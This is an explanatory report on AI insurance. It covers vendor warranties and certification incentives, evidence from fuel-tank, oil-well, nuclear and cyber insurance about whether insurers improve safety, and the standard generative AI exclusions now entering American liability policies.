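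Vendors also have some control over what they guarantee. InsuranceNewsNet reported that Armilla's original warranty protected customers if a product missed the performance and fairness figures its vendor advertised. Armilla's *AI Warranties Gain Ground* gives the example of a guarantee that a model will be 92 per cent accurate on a defined set of data. If the model normally scores 97 per cent, this guarantee costs the vendor very little, and customers learn only that the model will probably stay above 92 per cent on that data, not how accurate it is on other data. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) advises companies to define AI performance and the scope of a warranty carefully to reduce their own risk. This is sensible for vendors, but it means customers have to read the definitions.

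The payout on Armilla's early warranty was also modest. The news site Pulse 2.0 reported that a customer would get back the product's licence fee. A property manager who paid $5,000 for an AI agent and lost $50,000 would have received a tenth of the loss.

### Proof of cover as a condition of sale

In Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), Kvist describes AIUC's certificate and insurance as ways to create confidence between AI agent companies and their customers. There is some evidence that this works, but nearly all of it comes from companies that sell the cover.

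Armilla's *AI Insurance* (2026) gives the most specific examples, which involve three unnamed vendors. A voice-agent start-up needed AI insurance before a call-centre customer's purchasing department would approve the contract. A maker of image and video models needed cover for copyright claims to close its first seven-figure deal with a Fortune 100 company. A pharmaceutical company asked the third vendor for evidence of cover against hallucinations, regulatory violations and copyright infringement. According to Armilla, each customer had already approved the product and lacked only proof of cover.

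If that is accurate, insurance did affect these sales, probably by assuring customers that someone could pay if the product failed rather than by helping them judge which product was safer, which they had already decided. That assurance is reasonable to want when a start-up promises a customer up to $10 million in compensation and has $2 million in the bank. However, an unsafe start-up with the same policy could offer the same proof that it could pay.

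Armilla also advertises that it can put cover in place within 24 hours, while AIUC-1 takes most applicants four to eight weeks. Newsmax reported that Armilla tests models first, so the 24 hours may begin after the tests. But customers who receive proof of cover obtained that quickly have no way to know how closely anyone examined the product.

Armilla expects proof of AI cover to follow the path of SOC 2, a common audit of a company's security controls, which went "from differentiator to box check". It cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that 90 per cent of AI vendors will use insurance-backed performance guarantees by 2028. If that happens, customers will learn little about a vendor from the fact that it has a guarantee, but they might learn something if it has none, as they would if a delivery company had no car insurance.

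Armilla says that large buyers now also require vendors to compensate them for harmful outputs and to guarantee performance in writing. These contract terms may do more than proof of cover, because a vendor that bears part of a loss has a reason to avoid it. But Armilla warns that ordinary technology errors and omissions policies often exclude liabilities that a vendor takes on by contract. A customer might therefore have a guarantee and proof of insurance, but find that the insurance does not pay for the guarantee.

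Patricia Thaine, chief executive of Private AI, says in a testimonial for Armilla that its warranty helped speed up discussions with large companies. Konrad (2025), in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*, reported mixed reactions from founders to AIUC's certificate in the week it launched. An insurer could get better evidence of whether cover helps sales by offering it early to a random half of its applicants, then comparing how many deals each half closed and how long they took. To find out whether customers were choosing safer products, the insurer would also have to check whether cover helped safe vendors more than unsafe ones.

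### The assessor's own interests

LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes plans for private organisations to certify frontier developers. The developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, which gives the certifiers a financial reason to be lenient. An insurer has the advantage of risking its own money on its assessment, but developers usually choose and pay their insurers too. And an insurer with a $25 million limit has a stake in only the first $25 million of harm.

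The advantage is weaker still at AIUC, which, like Armilla, assesses customers while other insurers pay the claims. AIUC charges vendors a yearly certification fee, which Kvist confirmed is five or six figures. Dattani said insurers would also pay AIUC an amount that depends on their profit from its policies, so AIUC would earn much less after large losses.

Some invented figures show how these incentives compare. Suppose AIUC charges $100,000 for a certificate and receives 15 per cent of the insurers' profit on a pool of 100 policies. In a year without a disaster, the pool earns $30 million and AIUC's share is $4.5 million. A $25 million loss would cut that share by $3.75 million. If AIUC certifies a vendor that adds one percentage point to the chance of such a loss, it would lose $37,500 on average but collect a $100,000 fee. The insurers would lose $212,500 on average.

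The risk of losing its insurers could stop AIUC from doing this. Kvist says they would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. If the business is worth $50 million and one such loss would end it, certifying the risky vendor costs AIUC another $500,000 on average, far more than the fee. In this example, its reputation matters much more than its share of the profits. That makes AIUC more like a credit rating agency than its founders suggest, since Kvist objects to the comparison on the grounds that agencies such as Moody's had nothing at stake except trust. Still, AIUC has to keep the trust of a few insurers that see every claim, which is probably harder than keeping the trust of thousands of investors.

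Those insurers may not keep all of the risk either. An insurer that passes 80 per cent of a $25 million policy to reinsurers can lose only $5 million, so it has less reason to repeat AIUC's tests. The reinsurers have more at stake but less direct contact with the product. A customer would need to know each company's share of the risk to judge how carefully any of them had checked the product, and announcements rarely include those shares.

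The companies that shape the standard also have interests in it. UiPath is a founding technical contributor to AIUC-1 and holds its certificate, according to a UiPath press release. AIUC accredits the auditors. When UiPath passed, the chief executive of its auditor, Schellman, told IT Brief UK that UiPath was "setting a meaningful benchmark for the industry". None of this shows that the audit was lenient. Agent builders know which safeguards work, and AIUC also consults security leaders at buyers such as JPMorgan Chase, who have good reason to want strict tests.

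People who sell insurance benefit when customers worry. After AIUC published estimates of the losses AI agents could cause, some industry figures called the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Dattani replied that businesses cannot adopt AI unless they know that someone has measured and managed the risk. Both claims could be true, but AIUC does better if customers are nervous about agents in general and confident about the ones it has certified.

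### Ratings that anyone can look up

American car buyers get much clearer information from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. It rates each model from good to poor in several kinds of crash test. Anyone can look up the ratings before buying, and they don't depend on the manufacturer's insurance. Dattani names insurers' crash tests as one of AIUC's inspirations. But vendors choose whether to apply for AIUC-1, and customers have to ask the vendors for the results.

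A similar institute for AI could give both repair-booking agents the same 300 hard messages about gas leaks and publish the results. If agent A misfiled three and agent B misfiled 30, a property manager could understand the difference without seeing a premium or reading a policy. Agent A's developer could then charge more for its agent, even if no insurer gave it a discount. Insurers would probably have to pay for the tests together, because an insurer that paid alone and published the results would help its rivals set their prices, while customers would learn nothing from results it kept private.

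AI ratings would be harder to keep accurate than car ratings. A car's design usually stays the same for at least a year, while an agent may run on a new model next month. Developers could also train their agents on published test messages, so the institute would need new ones for each round. The same agent can also behave differently for customers who give it different tools and instructions. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC suggests that an assessment record should identify the configuration tested, the date, any unresolved findings and the changes that would require a new assessment. A public rating would need the same details. AIUC is also experimenting with certificates for an agent as a particular customer has set it up. A bank might well pay for one, but most property managers would have to rely on a rating for the most common set-up.

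## What insurance did to safety in other industries

It is hard to measure whether insurers make their customers safer, because the people and companies that buy insurance differ from those that don't. For example, people who buy more cover against natural disasters tend to take more precautions. Trout reports that this is probably because worried people do both. Anyone who compared insured homes with uninsured ones would therefore credit the insurer with precautions that the owners would have taken anyway. The most informative studies avoid this problem by examining laws that forced a whole group of companies to change their cover at the same time.

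### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

Before 1990, nearly all underground fuel tanks at petrol stations were single-walled and made of bare steel. Steel corrodes, and leaking fuel can spread into drinking water. American rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to show that they could pay for a clean-up. Most could do this by buying private insurance of at least $1 million per leak or by joining a state fund.

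Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged petrol stations the same price whatever their risk, so a station with old steel tanks paid no more than one with new fibreglass ones. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund with a higher petrol tax. Michigan closed its fund, so station owners there had to buy insurance from private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks.

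*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used 14 years of records from individual stations to compare Michigan with surrounding states that kept their funds. The share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 per cent relative to those states, which corresponds to more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, this saved roughly $400 million. The paper attributes the fall to the new prices, which gave owners a reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they failed.

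This design avoids the problem with the worried homeowners. Taxpayers subsidised the state funds, so careful and careless owners alike used a fund wherever one existed, and Michigan's owners all lost that option at the same time. The 1988 rules also required owners to protect old tanks against corrosion by 1998, which would have reduced leaks, but the neighbouring states faced the same deadline. An owner whose premium depends on past leaks has a new reason to hide them, but the penalty for failing to report a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, so unreported leaks probably explain little of the fall.

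A bigger limitation is that Michigan's owners moved from one kind of insurance to another. A fund that charges everybody the same price gives owners very little reason to be careful, so the study compared private insurance with a weak alternative. It is good evidence that prices based on risk can change behaviour when an insurer can tell a good tank from a bad one. But it can't show that insured stations leaked less than uninsured ones would have, which is the comparison needed to test for what Trout calls a net regulatory effect.

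There are reasons to think insurance would win that comparison too. Many stations are small businesses, and cleaning up a large leak can cost more than all the profit a station will ever make. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines after a leak don't work well on such firms, because they can escape the fines by declaring bankruptcy. They argue that firms also ignore orders to manage the risk properly. Insurance can do better, because the owner pays for the risk every year.

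### Oil wells in Texas

A study of oil and gas producers comes closer to providing the missing comparison. Before a 2001 Texas law, a small producer could drill carelessly and leave the clean-up to others by going bankrupt. The law required producers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based the premiums on a producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

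*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measured the requirement's effects using the state's administrative records. Small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially, and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests that the cost of this production to society may have exceeded its benefit.

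Texas became cleaner at least partly because other firms took over work from producers that couldn't pay for their accidents. The insurer only had to charge enough to make drilling less attractive to those producers, without teaching anybody to drill more carefully. The state also deserves much of the credit for requiring the coverage, since such producers had little reason to buy it voluntarily.

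A similar requirement for AI might reduce harm by moving business from small developers to large ones, even if no developer became more careful. This shift helped in Texas because the larger firms had better records. Nobody has shown that larger AI developers have better records, and the largest also train the most capable models, whose failures could do the most damage.

### Drivers and polluters

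Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied American car insurers that offer a possible discount to drivers who agree to be monitored. According to Trout's summary, safer drivers were more likely to accept the offer, and those who accepted then became 30 per cent safer.

These two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose drivers who would accept monitoring have 8 accidents a year per 100 drivers, while the rest have 10. Monitoring cuts the first group's accidents by 30 per cent, to 5.6. The insurer sees a gap of 4.4 accidents between monitored and unmonitored drivers, but monitoring caused only 2.4 of it. An AI insurer that advertised how few claims its certified customers made would likewise be reporting both effects combined.

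The 30 per cent figure also applies to volunteers, who may be the people most willing to improve. Drivers reluctant to sign up might improve less, or they might improve more because they have more bad habits to correct. The baseline is again an insured driver, but one whose insurer doesn't monitor their driving.

In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) studied what happens when more drivers become insured. Trout describes their study as strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. This is compatible with the result on monitoring, because insurance could weaken a driver's reasons for caution and monitoring could restore some of them. Neither result shows whether a monitored driver is safer than an uninsured one.

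Studies of pollution insurance also have mixed results. Trout cites *New Evidence of Moral Hazard* (Chen and colleagues, 2022), which reports evidence of moral hazard among firms with environmental liability insurance. He also cites a 2023 study of a Chinese insurance scheme as showing a weak improvement at best. He reads this research as showing that insurance can increase frequent, minor pollution but reduces catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. This matters for AI because he expects insurers to do the most good on catastrophic risks.

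The fuel tanks fit that pattern badly. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that there are about 6,300 new leaks a year in the US, and the average clean-up costs $125,000, about as much as a serious car accident might cost an insurer. A bad leak could ruin a small station, which may be why owners responded so strongly to the premium. But the insurers covered a common accident with a well-understood cause, so their success in Michigan is much better evidence about AI failures that happen every week than about ones that have never happened.

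### Engineers who inspect nuclear plants

Nuclear power is a better test of what an insurer can do when accidents are too rare to provide useful statistics. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), through which insurers jointly cover US commercial nuclear plants, has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff who regularly inspect the plants. Trout explains that each inspection produces an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the plant's basic premium.

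A plant can therefore pay more for poor practice even if it has never had an accident. This solves the problem in the earlier example, where an insurer relying only on claims would have needed 590 years of records before it could reward the developer's safety work through the premium.

ANI's ratings also correlate with reports by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body. That index is usually private, so it is a fairly independent check. However, all three groups inspect the same plants and may agree because they notice the same obvious problems, in which case ANI adds little to what the regulator already knows. No AI insurer has published comparable evidence for its ratings.

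The insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate. Some of this accuracy may be luck, because insurers tend to charge more when they are unsure of a risk, and a high premium looks like a high estimate of the danger.

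It is harder to show that ANI made the plants safer. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that critical safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold while each plant produces more energy, and he gives insurers a good share of the credit. But the law requires plants to carry insurance, so there are no uninsured plants to compare them with. The regulator and the industry body were also working on the same plants in the same years. ANI shows that an insurer can inspect closely and use what it finds to help set prices, but nobody knows how many accidents this prevented.

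Reactors are also easier to inspect than AI systems in one important way, because a plant changes little in the few months after an engineer visits.

### Cyber insurance as the closest precedent

Cyber insurance covers software that changes constantly and whose weaknesses customers cannot see. As with AI insurance, many people first expected insurers to reward safety that the market had ignored, but after two decades some of the closest observers of cyber insurance have become pessimistic.

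The cyber insurance market grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people when somebody had stolen their personal data. Many of those people sued. By 2015, companies that suffered a breach spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying the victims. Insurers offered to pay these bills, and later added cover for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment.

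In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. The government hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, offer discounts for them, and update their requirements every year, faster than any regulator could. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that the market grew but security did not improve as hoped. Schwarcz is a law professor and Wolff studies cybersecurity policy. They make the argument at greater length in an August 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, and summarise it in a post of the same title.

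Part of the trouble was a lack of data. The law made companies report stolen personal data, but most victims of other attacks kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods whenever defences improved, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020 ransomware claims jumped unexpectedly, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

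Insurers also struggled to tell secure companies from insecure ones. Most rely on long questionnaires. They might ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company that protects 980 of its 1,000 accounts this way can truthfully answer yes, and an attacker can get in through the other 20. A proper technical examination would find those accounts, but brokers and customers dislike intrusive checks, and an insurer that insists on them may lose business to one that doesn't.

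Most cyber insurers base their prices on a company's revenue and industry. This can be profitable for the insurer but do nothing for security. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies of the same size and industry, half secure their logins properly and have a 1 per cent chance each year of a $2 million ransomware loss. The other half have a 4 per cent chance. Expected claims are $20,000 a year for a careful company and $80,000 for a careless one, an average of $50,000. The insurer charges every company $100,000.

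The insurer's loss ratio, the share of premiums it pays out in claims, is then 50 per cent. Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 per cent, so this one is doing well. But if a careless company spent $30,000 a year on better security, it would reduce expected claims by $60,000 and its premium would stay the same. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that such prices signal to companies that their security spending isn't worthwhile.

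The most damaging practice they describe comes after an attack, when the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. That lawyer may not want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because the victims could obtain the document and use it in court. Running the investigation through a lawyer can keep its findings confidential. Trout, who disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about much else, adds that these lawyers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the attacked company.

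This undermines the argument for relying on insurers to collect safety information. An insurer may have thousands of claims on file and still not know which precautions would have prevented them. The same could easily happen with AI. If agent B misfiles a gas report and a neighbour sues, the property manager's lawyer has a strong reason to discourage a written explanation of what went wrong. The developer may then never find out that its agent misses gas leaks.

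Insurance can also encourage attackers. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that ransoms paid by insurers finance more attacks, which then increase demand for insurance. Insurers that cover kidnapping, however, have worked hard to keep their policies from attracting kidnappers. Trout reports that scholars attribute this to the small number of insurers in that market, which makes it easier for them to coordinate.

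### Did insurers spread better security?

In *Healthy Insurance Markets*, Trout replies that this picture is out of date. Many cyber insurers now continuously scan their customers' systems for weaknesses, sometimes using data from the cloud companies that host them. They have also agreed to require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which watches individual computers for signs of an attack. He thinks this proves that insurers can find precautions that stay useful as attackers adapt.

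Requirements like these could improve safety where the prices did not. In the invented example, a rule that brought the 500 careless companies up to the standard of the others would cut expected claims by $30 million a year. The insurer would only need to check that companies complied, without having to know which ones had been careless.

The evidence that this happened on a large scale is thin. Trout gives no figures for how many companies adopted the controls because an insurer demanded them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s, but offers no data. Companies had other reasons to adopt it, including the ransomware that alarmed the insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require such controls, but doubt that insurers know which controls matter most or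 whether customers maintain them properly.

The cyber insurance market's finances slightly support Trout's side. The 2017 NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet the loss ratio for American cyber insurance that year was only 32.4 per cent. Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised premiums. In his longer article, Trout reports that both have since returned to about their earlier levels. So claims must have fallen too. Better security could be the reason, but insurers also exclude the worst attacks or set low limits on cover for them, and attackers may have moved to other targets.

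Trout blames the spike on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. The pandemic can't fully explain the spike if Schwarcz and Wolff are right that it began in 2019. In any case, Trout concedes that healthy loss ratios are little evidence of whether insurers charge individual companies the right price, so the two sides disagree less about the past than they appear to.

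A useful study would compare similar companies whose insurers imposed the requirement at different renewal dates, and count the successful attacks on each group. If attacks fell soon after each group's renewal, that would suggest the insurers' requirement caused the drop.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risk to be harder for insurers than cyber risk. Companies rarely have to report AI failures, and in some cases nobody will know that AI played a part. For example, a company hit by malicious software may never learn that a chatbot helped write it. There is also less agreement about which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff make exceptions for self-driving cars, whose crashes are public and easy to count, and for narrow performance guarantees like Munich Re's.

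An insurer can test an AI agent more cheaply than a company's whole computer network, because it can attack a copy of the agent thousands of times without disrupting anybody's work. Trout emphasizes this advantage, and AIUC's simulated attacks already go well beyond a questionnaire. But Testudo's one-hour quotation looks a lot like ordinary cyber underwriting. If customers prefer quick quotations, competition could push AI insurers to underwrite the way cyber insurers do.

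### Preventing losses or limiting the damage

Schwarcz had already made a more general case with Kenneth Abraham in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), so the two critiques are not independent. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers use deductibles, prices and conditions to keep customers careful, but they object to calling this regulation. Insurance itself makes customers less careful, they argue, and an insurer that undoes part of that effect has only limited the damage from its own product. To count as a regulator, it would have to reduce losses below what they would have been without insurance.

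By that standard, several of the success stories are less impressive. Michigan's insurers did better than a badly designed state fund, and the monitored drivers did better than unmonitored drivers who were also insured. The Texas case is stronger because the law introduced insurance where small producers could previously have escaped the cost of their accidents, and outcomes improved.

Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that an insurer might not try very hard because its rivals can copy what it learns without paying for the research. Suppose a cyber insurer with a tenth of the market could spend $5 million to learn which controls stop ransomware. The answer would save $20 million in claims across the market, but only $2 million of that would come from the insurer's own customers. Its rivals could get the rest by reading its new application form and copying the requirements. A customer that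 has become much safer may even stop buying insurance.

The evidence seems to fit this explanation. Trout cites research, including a study of Swiss housing insurance, that found that monopoly insurers spent more on prevention. ANI, which has a staff of engineers, also has a monopoly on some of the cover that nuclear plants must carry. Insurers can avoid the problem by sharing the cost, as American car insurers do with their crash tests. Cyber insurers have mostly not managed this, and two groups have only begun to pool some of their loss data.

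Elsewhere, insurers have not focused on preventing harm. Trout cites research by Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who found that insurers of company directors often do little to reduce misconduct. Shauhin Talesh found that companies insuring employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits and did less to promote fair workplaces.

Even so, Abraham and Schwarcz agree that specialised insurers can be quite effective. Trout builds on this concession, noting that the best-known successes nearly all involve mutuals, whose policyholders keep the savings from any accident the insurer prevents. But scholars may have studied those mutuals because they were impressive and overlooked others that did nothing useful.

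### Which of the conditions for success AI meets

Four conditions recur in the more successful cases: the insurer could observe the precautions that mattered, losses were frequent or inspection was intensive, the insurer specialised in the industry, and the law was clear about who had to pay. No study has separated the effects of these conditions, so it isn't clear which are essential, and AI only partly meets each one.

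A fuel-tank insurer can ask what a tank is made of and how old it is, and an AI insurer can similarly check payment caps, activity logs, and who has access to a system. Even these basic measures are often missing. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13 per cent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of those had no access controls for their AI systems. They take this as a sign that AI is hard to secure, but it also suggests that an insurer could help simply by requiring access controls. It is much harder for an insurer to observe the precautions a frontier developer takes while training a model.

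To judge how safe an AI system is, an insurer needs either frequent losses or intensive inspection. Fraud filters and customer-service chatbots make enough mistakes for an insurer to learn from. Disasters are too rare, so somebody would have to inspect the developer as closely as American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) inspects a reactor. Today's premiums are too small to fund that. At the lower end of the usual range, a $25 million policy brings in $75,000 a year, which might not pay for one good engineer even if the insurer had no claims or other costs.

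AIUC, Armilla and Testudo specialise in AI, but other companies bear most or all of the losses on their policies. By contrast, the insurers behind ANI both inspect nuclear plants through it and pay for accidents. Over time, they have passed less of the risk to reinsurers.

**Clear liability.** Federal rules made tank owners show that they could pay for leaks, and nuclear law settles in advance who pays after an accident. Trout's other example is workers' compensation, which made American employers responsible for injuries at work from the 1910s. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. He gives no comparison group, and machinery and working practices changed considerably in those years, but it was clear whose insurer would pay. AI performance guarantees offer similar clarity. Liability is less clear when a neighbour sues over a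 misfiled gas report, because the property manager, the developer or the model provider might have to pay. Until courts have decided a few such cases, each company's insurer can hope that one of the others will pay.

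## Why insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies

An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from an insurance policy. For example, a property manager's insurer can exclude gas explosions if it wants somebody else's insurer to pay for them. Insurers usually add exclusions through amendments called endorsements. In January 2026, American insurers gained standard endorsements for excluding generative AI, and many have filed them with state regulators.

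### Cover that nobody priced

Silent AI exists because ordinary liability policies are worded broadly. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that general liability policies cover "occurrences" and directors and officers policies cover "wrongful acts", and that these terms apply to new technology unless the policy excludes it. If an AI agent misreads a patient's chart and recommends the wrong diagnosis, the patient has an ordinary malpractice claim, and the doctor's policy should cover it even if it never mentions AI.

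Insurers had the same problem with hacking. Older policies covered some hacking losses because nothing in them excluded it. Insurers called this silent cyber, and they eventually added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. Anat Lior, the law professor who wrote *Insuring AI*, and the analyst Sonal Madhok expect the same change for AI. In a late 2025 paper for the broker Willis Towers Watson, quoted by Newsmax, they predicted that policies would soon address AI explicitly, "ending the silent coverage era". Insurers have since written some policy wording that excludes AI and some that covers it.

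Most of that era's cover is still in place. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is silent, according to the October 2026 Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. In July AIUC called such risks "largely unpriced", PYMNTS reported. Aon's figure matches the estimate by Trout and colleagues, though the two may share a source. Both estimates measure only the silent share of cover, not the size of AI losses.

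An insurer that doesn't know how much AI will add to its claims can exclude AI from its policies. Suppose it sells 10,000 general liability policies at $5,000 each, with prices based on claims from before its customers used AI. If AI adds $50 of expected claims per policy, the insurer expects to pay an extra $500,000 a year, which it can absorb. If AI adds $2,000, it expects to pay an extra $20 million out of $50 million in premiums. It could examine 10,000 customers to find out how much AI adds, or charge everybody more and lose some of them to rivals, but adding a one-page exclusion to every policy costs much less.

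Joe Lam, a vice president at the insurance data company Verisk, helped write its AI exclusions. He defended them to Carrier Management, saying that an insurer has to be willing to accept a risk for the premium it collects. Without exclusions, he said, underwriters might refuse to insure a customer at all. An exclusion could therefore let a shop keep its cover for injuries on slippery floors even if its insurer is worried about its chatbot.

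### One false statement under different wordings

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard forms that much of the American market uses. It offers insurers three versions of its generative AI exclusion for general liability, and each insurer can choose whether to use them. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes what each one removes:

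- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury and property damage (which insurers call Coverage A) as well as "personal and advertising injury" (Coverage B), a category that includes libel.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate part of the cover, for goods a business has sold and jobs it has finished.

Suppose a tenant asks the property manager's chatbot to recommend a plumber, and the chatbot falsely replies that a local firm lost its licence after flooding a flat. It tells other tenants and landlords the same thing, and the firm loses $300,000 of work. The firm sues the manager for libel, and the manager's lawyers cost $100,000. A general liability policy without an AI exclusion would normally pay the whole $400,000, apart from any deductible. With CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 attached, the manager would probably have to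 pay it all.

Insurers have also written AI exclusions for other policies. The insurance group W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. Fiduciary policies protect people who run employee benefit plans. Philadelphia Insurance has drafted an exclusion for its technology errors and omissions and cyber policy that applies to content the policyholder creates for someone else with generative AI while performing a service. Hamilton Select's professional liability exclusion applies to claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI.

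The table shows the likely results if a court reads each exclusion literally. The last column replaces the libel with a gas report that the manager's agent misfiled.

| Exclusion | Policy it changes | Plumber sues for libel | Neighbour sues over burns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | General liability | Pays | Pays |
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Excluded | Pays |
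| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | No effect | Excluded, if the claim falls under this part |
| Berkley | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, fiduciary | Excluded | Excluded |
| Philadelphia | Technology errors and omissions, cyber | Excluded for the developer, if the manager sues it | Depends on whether filing a message creates "content" |
| Hamilton Select | Professional liability | Excluded | Excluded |

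A generative AI exclusion could apply to the gas report even though the agent only sorted a message, because the ISO definition depends on what a system can do. The text of CG 40 48, in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The language model inside the agent can write, so the agent probably meets this definition.

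The definition is less clear about older kinds of AI. If the manager had used a model that gives each plumber a risk score, and the firm had lost its work because of a wrong score, a court would have to decide whether a score is a "response". Berkley's definition is clearer because it expressly includes predictions, recommendations and decisions. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* points out that this definition, read literally, could include tools companies have used for years.

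Berkley's exclusion also applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity". If one of the manager's employees repeats a false story from a trade newsletter whose editor used AI, the exclusion could apply even though the manager used none. Hamilton Select's exclusion wouldn't apply, because it requires use by the policyholder. Berkley's exclusion also applies to a company's statements about AI. If shareholders sued a developer's directors for overstating how safe its agent is, the directors' insurance might not cover the claim.

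The phrase "arising out of" makes all three ISO forms broad. Under CG 40 47, a contractor who used AI for a single estimate and did the rest of the job without it might lose cover for a later claim about that job. Rosanes quotes this warning from Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

### Permission to exclude AI

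An exclusion affects the property manager only if the insurer files the form with the state regulator, the form takes effect in that state, and the insurer attaches it to the manager's policy, usually at renewal. Someone must then make a claim that the insurer refuses to pay. Most of the published numbers describe the first two steps.

Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage had counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. The records come from every state except Minnesota, plus the District of Columbia, and 2,369 of them (58 per cent) were already in force. Nearly all concern policies that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

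This is the best count available, but it measures filings rather than policies that exclude AI. An insurer that files in all 50 of those jurisdictions could produce at least 50 records before it adds the exclusion to a single policy, and one record could lead to exclusions in thousands of policies. The count also omits most specialist insurers that operate outside the states' filing systems, which have been among the earliest to exclude AI.

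An insurer may file an AI exclusion without planning to use it soon. AIG, like W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. But it told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. A spokesman later told the Wall Street Journal that AIG adopts the standard forms automatically, and called this common practice in the industry. So some of the 4,078 records probably reflect routine updates rather than decisions about AI.

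Forecasts of rapid adoption therefore warrant some caution. George Lewin-Smith of Testudo, which sells cover for the losses these forms exclude, predicted in 2025 that 95 per cent of insurers would use the forms immediately. In July 2026 Lam did not know how many had adopted them. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites the 2,369 records and still calls the rollout "limited".

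Some exclusions are in use. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes one that it says comes from "an actual policy", and the key phrases match those in Hamilton Select's exclusion. The share of renewed policies that contain an exclusion would be a better measure of how common exclusions are. Without that figure, nobody can say whether they affect one business in fifty or one in three.

Verisk is considering further optional exclusions for other kinds of AI risk, including agents. Agents built on language models probably already fall under the existing definition, so a new form would add little for an insurer that uses CG 40 47. A form limited to agents could still help an insurer that is comfortable with a chatbot that answers questions but worried about one that books repairs or moves money.

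### The claims that worry insurers

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because the airline's chatbot had misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. A general liability policy probably wouldn't have paid for this, since the passenger lost money but suffered no injury, property damage or libel.

Wolf River Electric v. Google is closer to the hypothetical plumber's claim, but far larger. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company, says Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River blames this for $25 million in lost sales in 2024, as customers cancelled contracts. In April 2026 it was still seeking more than $110 million in damages, according to AI Central.

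Section 230, an American law from 1996, largely protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. According to a Moody's Analytics report cited by the Wall Street Journal, this protection may be less useful to AI companies because they help to create the content. If courts agree, a business whose chatbot libels someone will find it harder to use Section 230 as a defense. That prospect can worry insurers even before there is a judgment against Google.

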